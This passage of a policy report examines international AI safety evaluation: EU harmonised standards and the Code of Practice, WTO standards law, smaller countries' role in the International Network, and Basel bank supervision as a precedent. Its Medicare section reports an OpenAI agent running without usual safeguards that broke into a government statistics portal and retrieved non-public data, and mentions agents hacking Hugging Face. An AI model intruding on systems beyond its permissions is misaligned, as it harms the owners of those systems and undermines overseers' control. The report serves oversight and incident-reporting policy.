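The International Network can help with this shortage, and the Office has already run hacking tests in one of its joint exercises. But the Office can't share as freely in return, because the Commission must not disclose business secrets and other confidential information that it obtains for its proceedings. If it forced a developer to hand over a model and found a new way around the safeguards, it might be unable to tell Japan or Canada. UK AISI's contracts with developers can contain similar limits, but a developer can agree to relax them.

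### How a technical standard gains legal effect

The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that assesses credit or helps employers choose recruits. These rules require things like risk management and human oversight but leave out much of the detail. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are meant to fill it in. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the process, and the first standard to come out of it, on quality management, is a good example of how it works:

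1. The Commission asks for a standard and lists the legal requirements it should cover. In May 2023 it sent its request for the AI Act to CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, which accepted.
2. The two bodies' joint committee, JTC 21, writes a draft. Its experts join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but don't write the text.
3. The committee considers whether an international text would do. Under the Vienna Agreement between CEN and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a European standard can refer to an international one or adopt it whole. ISO and its sister body, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), already had a standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission decided that its goals and definitions didn't fit the Act and asked for a new text.
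4. National members and other interested parties comment on the draft in a public enquiry, and the members normally hold a formal vote. They approved the new text, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026.
5. The Commission checks the published standard against the Act. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

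Only the last step gives the standard legal effect, called a presumption of conformity. If a company sells software that ranks job applicants and follows a cited standard on human oversight, regulators must presume that the software meets the Act's human oversight requirements unless they can prove otherwise. A competitor can ignore the standard, but it must then show in some other way that it meets those requirements.

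### Who controls the text and the timetable

The EU keeps the final say over which standards gain legal effect, since the Commission can refuse to cite them. Under the EU's general law on standards, a member state or the European Parliament can also object to one, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw its citation.

If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or produce an inadequate text, the Commission can write its own rules, called common specifications. *Article 41*, in the European Commission's edition, also requires that no suitable standard has been cited or is likely to be within a reasonable time. A company that departs from a common specification must show that its own solution is at least as good. Common specifications give the Commission an alternative to relying on the standards bodies, but it needs enough experts to write the text itself.

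The EU has less control over who writes the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that companies and consultancies supplied more than half of JTC 21's members. Companies know how their products work and can pay someone to attend years of meetings, which helps explain their share. But that share also gives them a large part in deciding how much testing the law will require of them. The Act's introduction encourages a balance that includes small firms, consumer groups and environmental and social organisations, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40* shows, but this encouragement does not fund their participation.

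Delay has been the most obvious problem. The Commission moved its deadline from April 2025 to August 2026, and a Council of the EU timeline projected delivery in the second half of 2026. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures. The two bodies allowed JTC 21 to skip the formal vote on a draft that did well in the public enquiry, and asked it to form small drafting groups of already active experts, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation.

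These measures save time but give outsiders less influence. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that when the committee skips the vote, it deals with comments from the enquiry only in the next version. A disability group might point out that a bias test misses disabled applicants and still see the standard published with that flaw. According to CMS, some of the drafters themselves argued that the faster process would seriously harm standardisation.

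Even with these measures, the standards were not ready for 2 August 2026, when the high-risk duties were due to begin. In July the EU postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for systems built into products such as toys and medical devices. The main reason was that the standards were late, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The postponement did not change the powers over general-purpose models.

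Under the original timetable, companies would have had 16 months between receiving the standards and having to comply with the duties. If the last standard arrives in December 2026, they will have 12. The December date already looks optimistic, because the drafts on bias and data quality were not due for public consultation until September, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). The EU kept its power to reject a bad standard, but the committee's slow progress changed when an EU law took effect.

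### The Code of Practice

The EU chose a faster method than harmonised standards for general-purpose models. The Act provides for a code of practice, which a company can sign to show how it meets its duties. Independent experts wrote the Code after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. The drafting took about nine months, while the first harmonised standard took 38 months from request to publication.

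The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and find another way to show that it does.

Under the safety chapter, signatories should carry out state-of-the-art evaluations of the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The tests should show what the model can really do, and other evaluators should be able to repeat them. Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or they searched properly and found nobody qualified.

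That second exception could become a loophole, because good evaluators are scarce and a developer could set terms that few would accept. The AI Office can check how hard a company looked for an evaluator. It could also help private evaluators and other public institutes build their skills, which would make it harder for companies to claim that they couldn't find a qualified one.

Signing the Code brings a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, and the Commission must consider a company's commitments under it when setting a fine. But the Code gives no presumption of conformity and doesn't prevent an investigation. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it and may still face formal proceedings.

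The phrase "state-of-the-art" also lets outside work affect EU practice quickly. Once the Network published its guidance on automated tests in July 2026, the AI Office could ask signatories why they had not followed it, without any new law or standard. The EU is only one of the Network's ten members, but the Office still decides whether the guidance is good enough to expect developers to follow it.

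### When a voluntary standard binds a country that stayed away

A country that takes no part in ISO may still have to use its standards. When a government writes a technical regulation (a compulsory rule about products), Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires it to use any relevant international standard as a basis, including one that is nearly finished.

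A government can depart from the standard if the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as safety or national security. But it has an incentive to follow the standard, because if its rule does so for one of the aims listed in the agreement, the WTO presumes that the rule is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

The leading case, EC-Sardines, concerned tinned fish. A 1989 European regulation let sellers use the name "sardines" for only one species, *Sardina pilchardus*. Peru exported another, *Sardinops sagax*. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, allowed sellers to call that fish sardines if they added a qualifier such as the place it came from.

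In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled in Peru's favour. It held that the European rule contradicted the Codex standard and so could not have been based on it. The standard counted even if Codex had not adopted it by consensus, and the duty to use international standards applied even though the European rule was older than the WTO. The Appellate Body agreed with the Europeans on one important point, that the complaining country must prove the standard would be effective and appropriate, but it found that Peru had done so. The EU changed its rule in 2003.

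The same reasoning could apply to AI in products. Suppose ISO adopts a test for AI in medical scanners, and a country that sent nobody to the committee requires a different test. A government whose companies export scanners could challenge that rule at the WTO. The importing country might reply that the ISO test is three years old and misses the ways newer models fail. That would be a good defence if true, but the country would need capable evaluators to show it.

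Frontier models are a harder case because the agreement excludes services. A chatbot that runs in California and answers a user in Nairobi looks more like a service than a product, and the WTO's rules on services put much less pressure on governments to follow international standards. Model weights that anyone can download don't clearly fit either category. So the duty is clearest for AI inside physical goods and doubtful for the models that national safety bodies mostly test.

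Who wrote the standard also matters. In a 2012 dispute between Mexico and the United States over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna, the WTO's Appellate Body held that an international standard must come from a body open to at least all WTO members. The Network's guidance probably doesn't qualify while its membership is limited to ten, but it probably would if ISO adopted the same text. Drafts that a safety body ignores because they are voluntary could therefore become harder to avoid later.

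Enforcement is weaker than it was in 2002. Since the Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019, a government that loses a case has been able to leave it unresolved by appealing, unless both sides have agreed to arbitration. The duty still matters to governments that want to keep their trading partners' trust, but a large country could ignore it for a long time.

### Should safety institutes write international standards?

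Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, argues that AI safety institutes should bring their methods to bodies such as ISO. The institutes have technical staff, already work with one another, and can speak for the public interest. They also don't depend on selling standards, whereas ISO and the IEC charge for most of theirs. Fort compares three groups of countries that could do the work, one of which is the 11 signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a 2024 statement on AI.

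| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| United States and China, perhaps with those signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The wider membership of the ISO/IEC committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability, or understanding how a model works inside |

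The ratings are judgements, but they show the trade-off. A small group of experts can work fast but then struggle to persuade the countries it left out. Each national delegation in the ISO/IEC committee has an equal vote, which gives a small country more influence than it would have in talks with Washington.

Fort's first example looks less promising now. The members of the Network, most of which signed the Seoul Declaration, have not agreed on how bad a test result must be before it causes concern. A threshold also depends on how much risk a government will accept, which is more for ministers to decide than for evaluators.

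The main objection, which Fort accepts, is that ISO and the IEC are too slow. They typically revise a standard every five years, although a committee can start sooner. By the slower of UK AISI's estimates, the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every eight months, so it would grow about 180-fold in five years.

A token limit set by a standard could become outdated long before the standard is revised. Since extra tokens hardly helped the agents in the Network's 2025 hacking tests, a standard written that summer might reasonably have set the limit at 2.5 million per attempt. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was still improving at 40 times that number. An evaluator who followed the standard would have badly underestimated the model, and the next routine revision would not have been due until 2030.

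This is a good argument against putting particular tests, limits and scores into ISO standards, but a much weaker one against standards for sound working methods. In 2030, evaluators will probably still need to keep full logs, report how uncertain their results are and compare automatic grades with human ones. A standard can also describe a goal instead of a number. For example, it could require evaluators to keep raising the token limit until results stop improving, or to say clearly that they ran out of money first.

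The Network could therefore draft and revise its own guidance, and pass to ISO only the parts that still hold after several generations of models. Its guidance on automated tests was published about seven months after the meeting in San Diego, so it can correct a mistake fairly quickly. National bodies could share the work at ISO if one or two sent experts and the rest commented on drafts. That would be much cheaper for a small body than sending its only specialist to every meeting, and its national delegation would still have a vote.

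Europe is not ready to turn such methods into a harmonised standard for general-purpose models. The standards under way cover high-risk systems, and in September 2025 CEN and CENELEC postponed new proposals outside the Commission's request until the public enquiry on the existing drafts was complete. The Commission could still request a standard for evaluating models. It must make that request before it can write a common specification, which it could do if the committee failed to deliver. But a standard requested now could take three years, so for frontier models the AI Office will have to rely on the Code and its own evaluators in the meantime.

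## Smaller countries and the groups they can join

The EU AI Office can fall back on its own law and evaluators because it acts for a market of about 450 million people. Singapore, Australia and Kenya have far smaller markets and host none of the leading frontier developers. All three belong to the International Network, but they have little bargaining power and no special claim to see models before release.

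Smaller countries still make decisions about AI. A Kenyan regulator can warn mobile-money companies about a new kind of fraud, a Singaporean hospital can turn down a chatbot, and an Australian agency can change how its websites treat AI agents. Few of these decisions require access to an unreleased model or the hardest hacking tests, so a small safety body gains most from a network that gives it evidence for decisions like these.

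### What Singapore, Australia and Kenya bring

Singapore has contributed the most engineering, mainly by running the language tests and leading the work on fraud. It also started early. The government made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its safety institute. It had set up the centre in 2022 with S$50 million, which also paid for research on subjects such as privacy.

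Australia's institute is newer. The National AI Plan of December 2025 set aside A$29.9 million for it. Before then, the industry department took part in the joint tests. Australia has mostly repeated or checked other members' work. This taught its staff to run tests, but they have had little influence on the Network's written methods.

Kenya's spending is unclear. Its main contribution was a set of tasks based on local scams, which a richer institute could not easily have written without Kenyan help. So Kenya has had more influence on what the Network tests for than on how it tests. Neither Kenya nor Australia has written one of the follow-up papers on method, while Singapore has.

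The French institute advises starting from the decision to be made and running a quick test first, which can save a body with few staff a lot of work. Suppose Kenyan officials will warn mobile-money companies about a new chatbot if it helps with at least 30% of typical scam requests. Two people write 20 such requests in Kiswahili, and the chatbot refuses them all. The officials can stop there, because a chatbot that helped 30% of the time would have only about a 0.08% chance (0.7^20) of refusing all 20.

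If they would issue the warning at 5%, the same result is much weaker evidence against issuing it. A chatbot that helped 5% of the time would still refuse all 20 requests about 36% of the time, and the pilot would need 59 requests, all refused, to bring that chance below 5%. The pilot is therefore much too small for this decision, although it is big enough for the other one. Both calculations assume that the requests are a fair sample of Kenyan scams, and a partner abroad could not judge whether they are.

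### Who knew about the Medicare breach

Joint tests did not help Australia in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into a government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data from the portal. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

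OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing old training and evaluation runs, after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, the company emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and opened the email the following afternoon. On 15 September they confirmed the vulnerability and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency. The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

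Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Services Australia also contributed to the delays. OpenAI's email offered a briefing, but the agency did not contact the company for details until 22 September.

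| Period | Length | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August: from the breach until OpenAI had documented it | 54 days | Closer monitoring by OpenAI |
| 12 August to 10 September: until OpenAI sent the email | 29 days | A deadline for developers |
| 10 to 19 September: until the AI Safety Institute heard | 9 days | A named contact in each country |

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. The company now thinks it is better to warn even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the email.

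### What a rule on sharing incidents would have changed

Nobody seems to have had a duty to warn Australia. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to report such breaches. The EU requires companies to report serious incidents to its AI Office, and the American practices on notifying the government are voluntary and date only from October. The Network had published test methods but no commitment to pass on incident reports. Australia had signed an agreement with UK AISI in May, but UK AISI could only have passed on what it knew, and no foreign government is reported to have known about the breach before Australia did.

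A rule that only required governments to warn one another would therefore have changed nothing, so the duty to report has to start with the developer. If OpenAI had been required to report the breach within three days of documenting it, to a contact who would tell the AI Safety Institute the same day, the institute would have heard by 15 August, 35 days before it did. A reporting deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI had not yet noticed what its agent had done.

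Those 35 days mattered because the vulnerability in the website was still there for others to find. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between detecting a vulnerability and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

A network would help most with incidents that form a pattern. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. If each victim tells only its own government, each government may think it has an isolated case. After the Hugging Face attack, the Network could have warned members to search their server logs for similar break-ins. Australia might still have found nothing, but it would have had a reason to look in early August.

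Sharing incident reports also has risks. An early report may be wrong, and a detailed one could show criminals how to get in before the victim has fixed the vulnerability. So the victim and its national cyber agency should get the technical details first. Other countries should get a short description of what the agent did and which kinds of system to check, then the rest once the vulnerability is fixed. Thurnherr's advice to keep reports of cyber incidents at developers away from the Network is too cautious for these short descriptions, which contain no trade secrets and little that would help an attacker.

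Australia plans its own rules. On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review in which the AI Safety Institute took part. Albanese described reporting as mandatory, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review only recommends that officials consider it and sets no start date. The government also plans to introduce legislation in 2027 for an AI regulator that can evaluate models and impose penalties.

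The penalties will have to be large, because a developer that stays silent may never be caught. If a company expects to lose A$1 million in business by reporting, and sees a 5% chance of being found out if it doesn't, the penalty for silence has to exceed A$20 million. The government can also make reporting cheaper. HeadTopics expects companies that report in time to get some protection from penalties, which seems sensible as long as it doesn't excuse careless monitoring.

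### Five groups with different members

By the end of 2026, smaller countries could join, or at least follow, several international groups. Some share methods, and others consist mainly of a statement by political leaders.

| Group | Members or signatories | Evaluation | Incidents | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The International Network | Ten members, including the EU | Joint tests and common methods | No published duty to warn | None |
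| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding countries, including China and Russia | No test methods announced | No alert system announced | Unclear |
| September call | 20 countries and the European Commission | Testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators | Shared reports of serious incidents | None |
| Paris Declaration | Nine governments and nine companies | Common framework and a public repository of findings | Early warnings and perhaps a new mechanism | None stated |
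| Manchester Compact | None yet; a British proposal for 2027 | Independent checks | Disclosure of risks and incidents | Not settled |

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the most formal of these groups. Its founders signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July to create an independent intergovernmental organisation based there. They include Brazil, Cuba, Serbia, ten African countries and 12 Asian ones, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) summarises the agreement's stated aims as promoting cooperation and making AI beneficial, safe and fair. These aims are too general to show whether WAICO will test models or only discuss them.

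For some founders, access to investment and a say in future rules may matter more than tests. Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, said his country joined partly to help shape international AI rules, according to The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026). Kazakhstan has offered to host the first meeting and a regional office for Central Asia. It would struggle to get as prominent a role in a group led by the United States or the United Kingdom.

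Finland and Norway launched the call on 21 September. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts 21 countries besides the European Commission, but *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 20. The counts differ because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The signatories want companies to adopt mandatory testing before release and to give qualified evaluators enough access. They also want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

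The call doesn't say who would make the tests mandatory. A company's own promise doesn't bind it as a law would, and neither the United States nor China signed the call. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call also sets no thresholds and creates no agency.

AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights organisation, objected that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued that Europe and the United States could act at once by enforcing existing AI and hacking laws, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. The Medicare case gives this some support. Australian law prohibits computer intrusions, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, but the federal police opened no investigation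 because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law, but no court has ruled on that. The objection is weaker as a reason not to sign, because a government can enforce existing laws while it negotiates new ones.

The Manchester Compact is still a proposal. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the UK's 2027 G20 presidency to agree it. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The G20 is the only group in the table that includes both the United States and China. Australia is also a member, but Singapore and Kenya are not, so they would depend on an invitation or, in Kenya's case, on the African Union's seat.

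### Which countries belong to several groups

Canada is the only country that belongs to the Network in its own right and signed both the September call and the Paris Declaration. Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway also signed both texts. Finland and the Netherlands are represented in the Network through the EU, while Bahrain and Norway are outside it.

Australia, Kenya and Singapore signed the September call but were not among the Paris signatories on 9 November. France, Japan and Britain were among the Paris signatories but did not sign the September call. The United States and South Korea signed neither. None of the 13 WAICO founders named in press reports belongs to the Network, but Kazakhstan, one of the 13, signed the September call. So a country can join a Chinese-led organisation and still support independent testing alongside Western governments.

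Some of this variety may come from countries competing to write the texts. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggested that France and Britain stayed out of the September call because they preferred to launch their own texts, and both soon did. A large foreign ministry can follow all five groups, but if each took a fifth of one specialist's time, a specialist at a small institute who covered them all would have no time left for testing.

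Sending an evaluator to every follow-up meeting takes far more resources than signing a declaration. A small country could let its diplomats handle the political texts and reserve its testers for whichever group is developing methods, which is currently the Network.

### The Paris framework and its public repository

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) says more about evaluation than the September call does. In it, policymakers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They want shared standards, tools and methods to address loss of control and dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. They also recognise that the Network can help make methods and results comparable and available in more regions.

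The signatories agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. The repository could hold test tools, risk assessments, stress-test results and protocols for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A Kenyan official could then look up how a model performed in Kiswahili without asking a partner for the file or signing the declaration.

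Three things could limit the repository's value. Nobody has said who decides that a finding is too sensitive to publish, so developers and governments might withhold the most worrying ones. Developers could train their models on public test questions. And the Network's members had not agreed by February on how flexible a standard report should be. The repository would work best for full methods, results on released models and tests that evaluators no longer use for scoring. Every result would need a date, since a score from six months ago may describe a much weaker model.

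The developers' commitments are loose. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and five others agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing arrangements. A company could sign this without giving a new evaluator any access. The declaration has no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). BetaKit notes that Google and Meta did not sign.

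National authorities lose no power under the declaration. Companies promise to follow safety standards that competent national authorities set or recognise, and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. This suits a small country that wants to use foreign results but make its own decisions. It helps less if the country has no standards yet and nobody who can judge other countries' standards.

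The signatories recognised the value of agreeing how to classify incidents and of promptly sharing information about serious ones, but they promised only to explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. The Medicare breach suggests that it would, if developers have a deadline for warning governments and each government names someone to receive the warning.

### Should China be in the Network?

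China is not a member of the Network, and there are good reasons to keep it out of the more sensitive work. Members may share private tests and details of hacking methods. American and British testers also depend on what developers share with them, and developers would probably share less if they thought a Chinese government body might see it.

In the earlier example, nine partners, each with a 2% chance of leaking, created a combined risk of about 17%. Adding a tenth with a 20% chance raises it to 1 − 0.98^9 × 0.8, or about 33%. The 20% is invented, but an American official could object to the tenth partner even if they believed the chance was lower.

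The main reason to include China is that people everywhere use Chinese models. Many have public weights, which nobody can recall once they are out, so warnings are most useful before release. A Chinese partner might have got UK AISI and CAISI earlier and fuller access to Kimi K3. But membership would not guarantee this, as the Network doesn't give its members early access to American models either.

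A joint finding with a Chinese institute would also be unusually convincing. Governments that suspect CAISI of exaggerating the dangers of Chinese models may suspect a Chinese institute of understating them, but neither bias would explain why both reported the same weakness.

Keeping China out could also encourage rival standards. WAICO has announced no test methods, but if it adopts methods that differ from the Network's, a country that buys both American and Chinese models may get two sets of scores it can't compare. Large countries can run both sets of tests, but Kazakhstan or Kenya would probably have to pick one, and might pick the one that came with computing power and training.

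The Network should separate its work by how much secrecy it needs. It could invite Chinese evaluators to comment on its public guidance, compare translations and test models with public weights, but share private tests and unreleased models only within smaller groups of trusted partners. It already publishes its guidance, so little would leak. Washington might refuse even this, and Beijing might not accept a lesser role. Singapore could start smaller by running one public test with a Chinese institute and publishing the logs, which would not require the Network's permission.

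### Do small members only lend their names?

A critic might say that the Network's smaller members make an Anglo-American method look international. The written guidance gives this some support, since it draws mostly on NIST and UK AISI. When the Network adopts such a text, Kenya's membership helps make it look like the view of several continents, even if no Kenyan official changed any of it.

The usual argument for joining, that small countries would otherwise have no say, is correct. Staying out also wouldn't necessarily free them from the result, because trade rules could still press them to use any methods that ISO adopted for physical products. But membership only gives a country the chance to influence the text. The country also needs someone with enough time and expertise to read a draft, find the weak part and propose something better.

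The joint tests show that members other than the United States and the United Kingdom can do this, as Japan did with its suggestion about grading. The criticism therefore applies more to the guidance than to the tests, where members need knowledge that the large institutes don't have.

The Network could make the guidance fairer without giving anyone a veto. It could publish members' comments on each draft, explain why any were rejected, and let a member attach a short dissent. If a Kenyan evaluator thought the advice on sample sizes was useless for languages with few fluent graders, readers in other countries could see the objection and decide whether it applied to them.

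Smaller members should also sometimes lead. Kenya could design the next test of mobile-money fraud, choose the models and run them, while Singapore supplies engineers and the richer members pay for computing. Kenya would gain experience beyond grading, and the other members would get a better test than they could write themselves.

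## Bank supervision: common rules without enforcement

Bank supervisors have spent half a century agreeing on common rules that no international body can enforce, so their record is a useful guide to what the International Network might achieve. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten industrial countries set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision at the end of 1974, after the failure of a German bank, Bankhaus Herstatt, disrupted currency markets. The committee says it has since grown to 45 central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions.

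Under its *Charter*, the Basel Committee makes decisions by consensus, and they have no legal force. Members promise to write the standards into their own rules on time, let other members review the result, and promote global financial stability "and not solely national interests". They send officials senior enough to commit their institutions. A secretariat in Basel, staffed mostly by people on loan from the members, does the scheduling and drafting that the Network leaves to volunteers.

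### The 1988 rule

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its owners lose before its depositors and other lenders lose anything. In the early 1980s the capital ratios of the main international banks were falling while a debt crisis in Latin America made their loans riskier. A country that raised its capital requirements alone would have put its banks at a disadvantage abroad. The accord set out in the Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) was therefore meant to make banks safer and competition between them fairer.

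The 1988 Basel Accord required international banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. A bank calculated its risk-weighted assets by multiplying each asset's value by one of five weights, from 0% to 100%, and adding up the results. A loan secured on the borrower's home had a weight of 50% because such loans had rarely lost money. An ordinary company loan had a weight of 100%, as the political scientist Ranjit Lall explains.

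Suppose a bank has lent £100 million to home buyers and £100 million to companies. Its risk-weighted assets, in millions, are

0.5 × 100 + 1 × 100 = 150,

and it needs capital of 0.08 × 150 = £12 million. It could lose 6% of everything it had lent before its capital ran out. If it moved £50 million from mortgages to company loans, its risk-weighted assets would rise to £175 million and the required capital to £14 million.

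The rule treated all ordinary companies alike, and banks could exploit this. Suppose a bank has £100 million of company loans and judges that half are safe and need only 2% capital, while the other half are risky and need 14%. It would want £1 million for the first half and £7 million for the second, which adds up to the £8 million the rule requires. If it replaces the safe loans with equally risky ones, it should hold £14 million by its own estimate, but the rule still requires only £8 million.

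Even the definition of capital was partly a bargain. Banks that owned shares could count 45% of any unrealised gains on them as capital, if their national supervisor agreed. A bank whose shares had risen by £20 million could add £9 million to its capital, and would lose most of that £9 million if the market fell. One member wanted to count only core capital (mainly shareholders' money and published reserves), and the Committee recorded its objection in a footnote without naming the country. This is a precedent for letting Network members attach dissents to the Network's guidance.

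By 1999 about 100 countries had adopted the accord, though most had no seat on the Committee. *Regulatory convergence in the financial periphery* looked at why more than 90 jurisdictions outside the main financial centres did or didn't adopt its successor, Basel II. It found that regulators were influenced by the choices of their counterparts in countries linked to theirs by cross-border banks, professional networks and competition for capital. Countries don't yet face pressure this strong to adopt the Network's test methods, since a company doesn't lose foreign customers when its home government tests AI models differently.

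### From higher capital to banks' own models

The early results were good. *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999) reviewed more than 130 research papers for the Committee and found that the average capital ratio of major banks in the Group of Ten rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. The biggest increases were in countries that had started near or below 8%.

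We would expect that pattern if the rule was working, but pressure from investors could also have produced it. Jackson and colleagues couldn't fully separate the two. I think the accord deserves some credit either way, because a common ratio made it easier for investors to spot a weak bank.

They also found that banks had learned to get round the rule, partly by turning loans into securities and selling them. By March 1998 the ten largest American bank groups had about $200 billion of such securities outstanding, not counting mortgages. On average, this was more than a quarter of their risk-weighted loans. Banks had other reasons to sell loans, but for some banks the capital ratio was becoming less meaningful.

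The Committee responded by measuring risk more finely, and it let banks do much of the measuring. Banks had been allowed to use their own models for trading risks since the 1990s, and Basel II, published in 2004, let large banks do the same for loans. Banks had lobbied for this. *Bank capital adequacy under the Basel Capital Accords* describes how the Committee heard disproportionately from the Institute of International Finance, which represents international banks, and soon concentrated on approaches based on internal models.

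The British bank Northern Rock and the American investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers all counted as fully compliant with Basel II before they collapsed in the financial crisis, according to *Reframing International Financial Regulation After the Global Financial Crisis*. Still, it would be too simple to blame Basel II for the crisis, because the United States had not fully implemented it even by 2011 (Lyngen 2012), and Lall (2011) argues in *From Failure to Failure* that regulators abandoned it before it was fully in force.

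The failures do show that a good capital ratio was weak evidence of a bank's health. Northern Rock got into trouble because it could no longer borrow the cash it needed from week to week, a risk the ratio didn't measure. The Committee later added separate rules on cash and on total borrowing.

### The same loans, different answers

In 2013 the Committee published a study in which 32 large international banks assessed the risk of the same governments, banks and companies. They mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky each one was. For a bank with a typical capital ratio of 10%, the most extreme estimates would have moved the ratio up or down by about two percentage points.

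Suppose two banks have the same loans and £10 million of capital each. One reports a capital ratio of 12%, so it must have calculated its risk-weighted assets at about £83 million. The other reports 8%, so it must have calculated them at £125 million, or 50% more. The first bank appears to be well above the 1988 minimum and the second only just meets it, although they are equally safe.

Not all of this was manipulation. Governments and large companies rarely default, so honest analysts have little data and can reach different estimates of the risk. But a bank that chooses the lower estimate saves money, and a supervisor who sees only that bank's figures may not notice.

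In 2017 the Committee completed Basel III, its response to the crisis, and limited how much a bank could gain from using its own models. Once the limit is fully in force, a bank's risk-weighted total can't fall below 72.5% of the total under the standard weights. If the standard total is £150 million and the bank's models give £90 million, the bank has to use £108.75 million. At 8%, it then needs £8.7 million of capital instead of £7.2 million.

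### Peer review, and who has adopted Basel III

The Committee started reviewing its members' rules in 2012. By 2016 it had covered every member's risk-based capital rules, and many members brought theirs closer to the standard during the review. The largest members could still ignore a bad report. The EU kept exempting banks' derivatives trades with many ordinary companies from a capital charge, even after reviewers cited the exemption in 2014 as one reason for rating the EU's rules "materially non-compliant".

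The final package was still incomplete in both the United States and Europe in December 2026. American agencies proposed a version in 2023 that would have raised large banks' capital requirements by 16%, and a revision in 2024 that would have raised them by 9% for the very largest banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

In March 2026, U.S. banking agencies proposed reducing capital requirements instead. Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* puts the reduction at 2.4% for the largest banks. Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* gives a figure of up to 4.8%, possibly because it assumes all the proposals pass together.

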